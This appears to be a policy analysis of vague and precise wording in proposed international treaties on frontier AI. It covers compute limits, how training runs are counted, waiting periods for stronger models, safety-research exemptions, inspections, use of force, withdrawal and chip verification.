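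The Seoul commitments and the Council of Europe convention are still useful because they include a duty to disclose, which works even though their substantive standards are loose. The Seoul deadline led companies that had no published frameworks to publish them. Outsiders can now criticise Meta's "uniquely enable" wording or xAI's one-in-two limit because both are published. The Council of Europe's declarations will similarly show which governments exempt their companies from the main chapters.

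The White House accord is weaker on this point. The companies have agreed to announce a roadmap by 31 December, but the published list does not require them to name their auditors or release the findings. If they do neither, the accord could remain free of disputes whatever the audits find.

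## Which terms in a treaty on advanced AI could stay vague?

A treaty to limit advanced AI would have to bind governments that distrust each other, so it could not leave each party to decide the hardest questions for itself, as the White House accord does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft such a treaty in full and comment on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could well cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards it, but accept that the political will is missing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar treaty and asks how it should end.

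### Numbers, annexes and open words

The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Subject | What the draft fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, and approval in advance above 10²² | How to monitor approved runs (annex) |
| Chips | Groups with the capacity of more than 16 H100s must be in declared sites | The exact definition of an AI chip (annex) |
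| Chip factories | Monitoring starts when the chip is made | The list of equipment and the methods (annex) |
| Research | No figure | What would "materially advance" superintelligence |
| Inspection on suspicion | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 visits a year per country | What makes information "credible" |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | Which "extraordinary events" justify it |

Scher and colleagues use numbers because a numerical cap prevents disputes about what qualitative terms mean. They would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations. They call their figures guesses. They set the limit of 10²⁴ operations slightly below what developers used for near-leading models in August 2025, to leave a margin for better methods.

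The annexes follow the example of the NPT, which left inspection details to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. Some open definitions also matter less than they seem to. No sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, so the draft relies on the total capacity of a group of chips, which inspectors can calculate.

Research has no such unit, so the draft uses vague words and assigns a division of the treaty's technical body to interpret them. The division answers researchers' questions and can change what research the words cover. The United States and China are initially the only members of the executive council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions.

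Whether a term can safely stay vague depends largely on how the treaty uses it. The parties may never need to agree on what a phrase in the preamble means, but the same phrase in an inspection clause could determine whether foreign officials enter a military site.

### Stating the aim: "catastrophic risk"

If the preamble declared that the parties were "resolved to prevent catastrophic risk from advanced AI", one government might take this to mean the loss of human control over AI, while another might also include mass unemployment or a rival's sudden military advantage. They would notice the difference if a company kept within every limit but built a system that replaced a third of all office workers, because only the second government would consider this a catastrophe and say the treaty had failed.

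There is a good case for leaving the treaty's reasons for its limits vague. Scher and colleagues point out that governments may support a halt even if they don't worry about uncontrollable AI. Governments that agree to the same limits for different reasons have what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements in AI policy between researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with more distant ones. Rival states have more reason to suspect each other's motives, but the logic is similar.

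Stix and Maas also warn that an agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it can break down suddenly over a new question, because nobody has established how far it extends. Such an agreement is a stopgap, and it may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They describe agreement only on a broad principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI, as a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome because it hides the disagreement without producing any action. Their example of a sound agreement is a certification scheme with named safety tests.

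"Catastrophic risk" can stay vague in a preamble if the articles after it set definite limits. The phrase would be dangerous in a duty, such as one requiring each party to "prevent activities that pose a catastrophic risk". A government that considered mass unemployment a catastrophic risk could then accuse another of a violation, and no count or measurement would settle the dispute.

### Defining what the treaty covers

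A ban on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually understood as AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would be much riskier. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several families of definition to the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence about the jobs that AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and today's systems might score differently because the sources date from 2024 and 2025. But the definitions would still measure different things even if AI improved.

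If a treaty banned the release of systems with general intelligence but left that term undefined, a state could release a system that passed one test of general intelligence and cite another test that it failed. Leaving the term open might help get the treaty signed, since each side could keep its preferred definition. But the whole treaty would depend on that term, and Aguilera Briones stresses that whoever sets the definition also controls when regulation or contractual rights take effect.

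The draft's definition of superintelligence is just as hard to test, because it covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely demonstrate that ability. Under the draft, if a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties presume that it is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent or what its model can do.

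Their definition of AI is deliberately broad, and they admit it may be too broad because it might include a spellchecker. The advantage of a general term is that it can cover new methods, whereas a ban confined to present methods could encourage researchers to develop others outside it. The breadth does little harm here because the numerical limits mostly determine what the treaty restricts.

### An illustration: counting to 10²⁴

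A numerical limit helps only if the parties know what to count. Suppose a treaty bars training runs above 10²⁴ operations but doesn't define a run. A developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of text, and then 0.3 × 10²⁴ for later training, in which the model learns from the results of attempting tasks. The developer has exceeded the limit only if both stages count as one run.

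The developer's government counts two runs, both under the limit. A rival government counts a single run of 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is 10% over. They agree on every fact but disagree about what counts as one run. Their dispute resembles the one over the Soviet silos, which was about what a clearly stated percentage applied to.

Suppose another model wrote part of the text used for the initial training. Producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 2 trillion tokens uses about 0.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

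| What the parties count (× 10²⁴) | Without the generated text | With the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single stage | 0.8, allowed | 1.2, banned |
| All stages together | 1.1, banned | 1.5, banned |

A model that complies under the lenient reading would not comply if the parties counted the operations used to generate its training text. If they also counted the training of the model that wrote the text, which might have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations, no developer could use such text at all. But if they counted none of this work, a developer could have a large older model solve millions of problems and train a new one on the answers, leaving much of the computation out of the total.

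The draft doesn't fully settle the example either. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, but has no rule for adding runs together. It also bans later training above 10²³ operations, and the developer has used three times that. But the drafters comment that they meant this lower limit for models that existed before the treaty, so the later training is illegal under the article's text but possibly legal under the comments. Data generation appears in a list of development methods but not in the definition of a training run, so the 0.4 × 10²⁴ operations used for it apparently don't count.

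The drafters did foresee another counting problem. Chips can save time by using shorter numbers, and a developer might count 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers as only 0.8 × 10²⁴ standard 16-bit operations. The draft requires the higher figure to be used.

The advance approval requirement also makes the gaps less dangerous. Any training run above 10²² operations needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the two countries would normally argue about a run before it starts, and a dispute over a refused permit is much less serious than an accusation of cheating.

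The treaty should define "training run". The best argument against doing so is that developers will invent kinds of training that no list foresees, but the consequences of exceeding the limit are too serious to leave the term vague. Under the draft, an unauthorised run over the limit creates the presumption about superintelligence, which could, as a last resort, help justify a military strike. Without a definition, governments could reach that point because they added up the same figures differently.

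Defining the total in one sentence would remove most of the doubt. The total could include every operation that changed the parameters of the model or of any earlier model it was built from, plus those the developer and its suppliers used to generate training data. A developer can log all of these. Nobody can count the operations used to generate AI-written text that a developer collects from the public web, so the treaty should explicitly exclude them.

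### A waiting period for a much stronger model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants American legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Under Amodei's plan, developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

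The plan is for a national law, but a treaty could copy it, and Amodei has also called for coordination with China. Suppose a clause requires the wait for any model "much stronger than its predecessor". One government might judge strength by average scores on a set of tests, and another by whether the model can do something new, such as running experiments without help. A developer could also release ten models in a row, each 10% better than the last by some agreed measure. None would be much stronger than its predecessor, but the tenth would be about 2.6 times as strong as the model released before the first.

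A treaty that requires a waiting period for "much stronger" models might leave that term undefined, because nobody has a reliable scale of general ability and developers would design their models to score just below any fixed line. Under a national law, a regulator could judge each case and a court could review the decision, but the United States and China would have no such authority over them. They could avoid the problem by applying the waiting period to every new model trained with more than a set amount of compute. If they wanted to keep a comparison, they could at least measure from the last model that went through a waiting period, much as SALT II measured increases in silo size from the original volume.

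Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait for itself, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The number of days is precise, but three other points are not:

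- "Advances the frontier" could mean beating every rival's public model, or only Anthropic's own last one.
- Training may have no obvious last day, because developers often go on adjusting a model.
- Engineers might use the model to repair software that both safety and capability teams rely on.

Häggström finds Anthropic's promise of 14-day waits hopelessly weak. If six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes they might, the waits would add only 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the delay could grow over time. Loose wording does little harm in one company's experiment, since Anthropic can clarify it as it learns, but in a treaty each government would interpret the same words for its own companies.

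### Rights and exemptions

States with little advanced AI would probably ask for a guarantee like Article IV of the NPT, perhaps "the inalienable right of all parties to develop and use AI for peaceful purposes". Suppose a government then trained a model to design medicines, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It would say that the purpose was peaceful, and others would answer that the right applies only within the treaty's limits.

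The word "peaceful" would be even less useful here than in the NPT. Reactor fuel is not a weapon until somebody enriches it further and builds a bomb, but the drafters fear that a large training run could produce a model capable enough to be dangerous whatever its owner wanted it for.

A right to peaceful use could still attract members, and the parties could leave "peaceful" undefined if the next sentence stated that the right does not allow anyone to exceed the training limits. The draft offers practical benefits instead of a general right. Members can run existing models, train small ones without permission and buy chips from each other with a presumption of approval. The head of the technical body can exempt activities he or she "deems safe", even above 10²⁴ operations, unless the United States or China objects. "Safe" is vague, but the draft specifies who decides what qualifies, which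 Article IV of the NPT does not do for "peaceful".

Leaving "safety research" vague would cause more trouble. A clause exempting "research to improve the safety of AI systems" could cover only tests for dangerous behaviour and studies of how models work, or it could cover anything that makes a model more reliable, which is also what customers pay for. The two readings could conflict if a company trained a model to check its own reasoning, because the model would make fewer harmful mistakes but would also be better at designing its successor.

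The argument for a generous exemption for safety research is strong. The drafters want to keep the restrictions until researchers have a record of several years of solving safety problems, so without that research the halt might never end. But a developer can describe almost any improvement as safety work, and an inspector can't tell from the code why somebody wrote it.

The draft has no general exemption for safety research. It restricts research by its likely effect, such as greatly reducing the computation needed to build a powerful system, and lists safety evaluations among the activities that may receive special permission. Scientists can ask for a ruling before they start. Getting a ruling is slower than relying on a broad exemption, and officials may be too cautious, but a vague term does less damage when people can find out what it means before they act. A treaty could also exempt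 specific tasks, such as testing finished models, and require approval for the rest.

### Triggering an inspection

Under the draft, a member can ask for an inspection if there is "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Suppose American satellites show an unlisted building in China that gives off as much heat as a large data centre, and an informant reports that it contains AI chips. The United States might call this credible but refuse to identify the informant. China might respond that the heat and an anonymous report don't prove anything.

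A list of suspicious signs would show a cheating state what to hide, and no list could include every sign. The United States had a similar reason for refusing to tell Soviet officials which missile measurements it needed. But the accused state has a strong incentive to find the evidence unconvincing, and training could finish while the two sides argue.

The voting rule in the draft matters more than the word "credible". The executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block a visit to its own site even if "credible" were better defined. The treaty could instead allow each side a fixed number of inspections a year without justification, so the parties wouldn't have to agree on what is suspicious.

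The parties would still have to agree on the number, which can be very hard even when the number is easy to apply. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

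The draft also bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by satellites and other national means. The same wording led to the quarrel over encrypted missile tests. Data centres have many legitimate reasons to encrypt their traffic, so "impede" would probably cause disputes again. The parties could instead follow START I and specify which records an operator must hand over.

### Breach and exit

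The draft's vaguest terms govern some of its most serious measures. A member may take "necessary and proportionate" action if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. This action can include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware.

Suppose a state outside the treaty buys 50,000 chips and says they are for its hospitals. One member might see an imminent threat, and another an ordinary purchase. Scher and colleagues want the threat of force to be explicit so that it deters cheating. A vague trigger could help with this, because a state could stop just short of an exact one. But Resolution 1441 shows the danger of leaving the authority for an attack open to rival readings, especially when one side has forces ready. The executive council would review an attack only after it began,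 and its decisions need consensus, so neither the United States nor China could be condemned without its own agreement. The power to attack is therefore the term that most needs to be clear. The parties could require a joint finding beforehand, or leave force out of the treaty and rely on the existing law of self-defence.

Like the NPT, the draft lets a state withdraw because of "extraordinary events". A state might cite a data centre in a country outside the treaty, and others might reply that everyone had expected this, so it wasn't extraordinary. The phrase restrains a government very little, since the government itself decides whether an event qualifies. But nobody can list every reason for leaving in advance, and some states wouldn't join without a way out. Finke notes that many states still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, so even a familiar clause can leave it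 unclear who remains bound.

The definite terms of withdrawal have more effect. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must give up its larger groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. Finke recommends only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. With longer notice, an outsider might overtake members before they could leave. The 12-month period reflects a fear of members breaking out of the treaty, and the four-month period a fear of outsiders catching up.

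The treaty must also say when its restrictions can end because AI has become safe enough. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements and found none with specific criteria for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Conditions that accurately capture the risk are usually hard to verify, while easily verified ones, such as a date, are poor measures of it. Even when a condition seems testable, different tests can give opposite results. Finke cites a safety system that no tester defeated on all ten test cases during 3,000 hours of attacks. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

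Since nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke would leave it open for now. A new organisation would propose conditions during the treaty's first five years, and the parties would have to agree to them. TRIPS also set a deadline for reviewing its vague plant clause, but attached no consequence to missing it. Under Finke's proposal, the treaty would end if the deadline passed, unless the parties agreed to extend it for two years.

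That default gives an advantage to any government that wants to resume development, because it only has to refuse every proposed condition. The draft by Scher and colleagues lasts indefinitely by default, so refusing every condition instead helps a government that wants to keep the restrictions. The parties can leave "safe enough" undefined under either default, but the default determines who benefits from a delay in defining it.

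### Does fast change favour vague wording?

Many people see the speed of change in AI as a reason to avoid precise terms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a treaty that limited training runs to 10²⁴ operations would have to lower the limit 27-fold after three years, to about 3.7 × 10²², to keep the same level of ability out of reach. A ban on "dangerously large" training runs would not need to be amended in this way.

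When technology moves fast, however, cases that a vague term doesn't settle also arise sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each important new technique has a 5% chance of raising such a case. The yearly chance of a dispute is then 5% with one new technique a year and about 19% with four, close to the 20% at which the vague agreement in the earlier example was worth nothing. Leaving the word "heavy" undefined led almost at once to the dispute over the SS-19.

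Precise terms fail in a different way, by becoming outdated. Some models now become more capable when run for longer on each answer, without any new training, and Daley points out that a limit on training compute misses these gains. The parties could still agree on whether someone had broken the limit, but it would protect them less each year, and they might not notice until it was too late.

Rapid change therefore favours terms that are general or easy to adjust, which is different from being vague. A broad definition of AI can cover new methods, as the definition of a chemical weapon covers new poisons. Canfil's experiment suggests that lawyers can agree on how to apply general words to a new technology. The parties can revise the numerical limits. Under the draft, the head of the technical body may change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days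 if the United States or China objects.

They could also let the limit fall automatically by an agreed percentage each year unless both countries chose otherwise. Neither could then keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to negotiate. But a limit that fell by two-thirds each year would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. The drafters want to restrict research as well as computation partly because the treaty might otherwise eventually have to regulate ordinary computers.

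### What checking the chips could and couldn't settle

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, check serial numbers, measure electricity use and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matched. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables could effectively prevent large-scale training.

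Even to work out the total number of operations, inspectors would need more than a count of chips. A thousand H100s running for ten days at half their rated 8-bit speed would perform about 0.86 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. At 70% of the rated speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceed it. Inspectors would therefore also need trustworthy records of how much of the chips' capacity was used.

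Hidden chips are a greater problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. By their figures, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 1,000 would take only about 12 days, so a site that inspectors might miss could break the main rule that quickly.

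Even complete records could show only that a developer performed 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations and then 0.3 × 10²⁴, not whether the two should be added together under the treaty. They also wouldn't show whether a project was safety research or whether the resulting model was much stronger than the last. If two companies in different countries each trained part of a model, inspectors might see two lawful jobs unless the treaty required them to combine the figures.

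More monitoring can also make agreement harder. Daley warns that records of chip use could reveal a company's working methods or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers for war. Governments would then restrict access, which would raise more doubt about compliance and lead their rivals to demand more access. Daley proposes that inspectors collect only what they need to check compliance and let the inspected state verify what they kept. However, Daley doubts that anyone has shown this works against a hostile government.

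The parties would therefore have to decide how much doubt they could accept. A promise of "adequate verification" would be easy to sign, but opponents could later cite any imaginable way of cheating as proof that the checks were inadequate. A clearer goal might be a 90% chance of detecting a secret run of 10²⁴ operations before it finishes. Daley notes that detection comes too late to serve as a warning if somebody has already copied the model.
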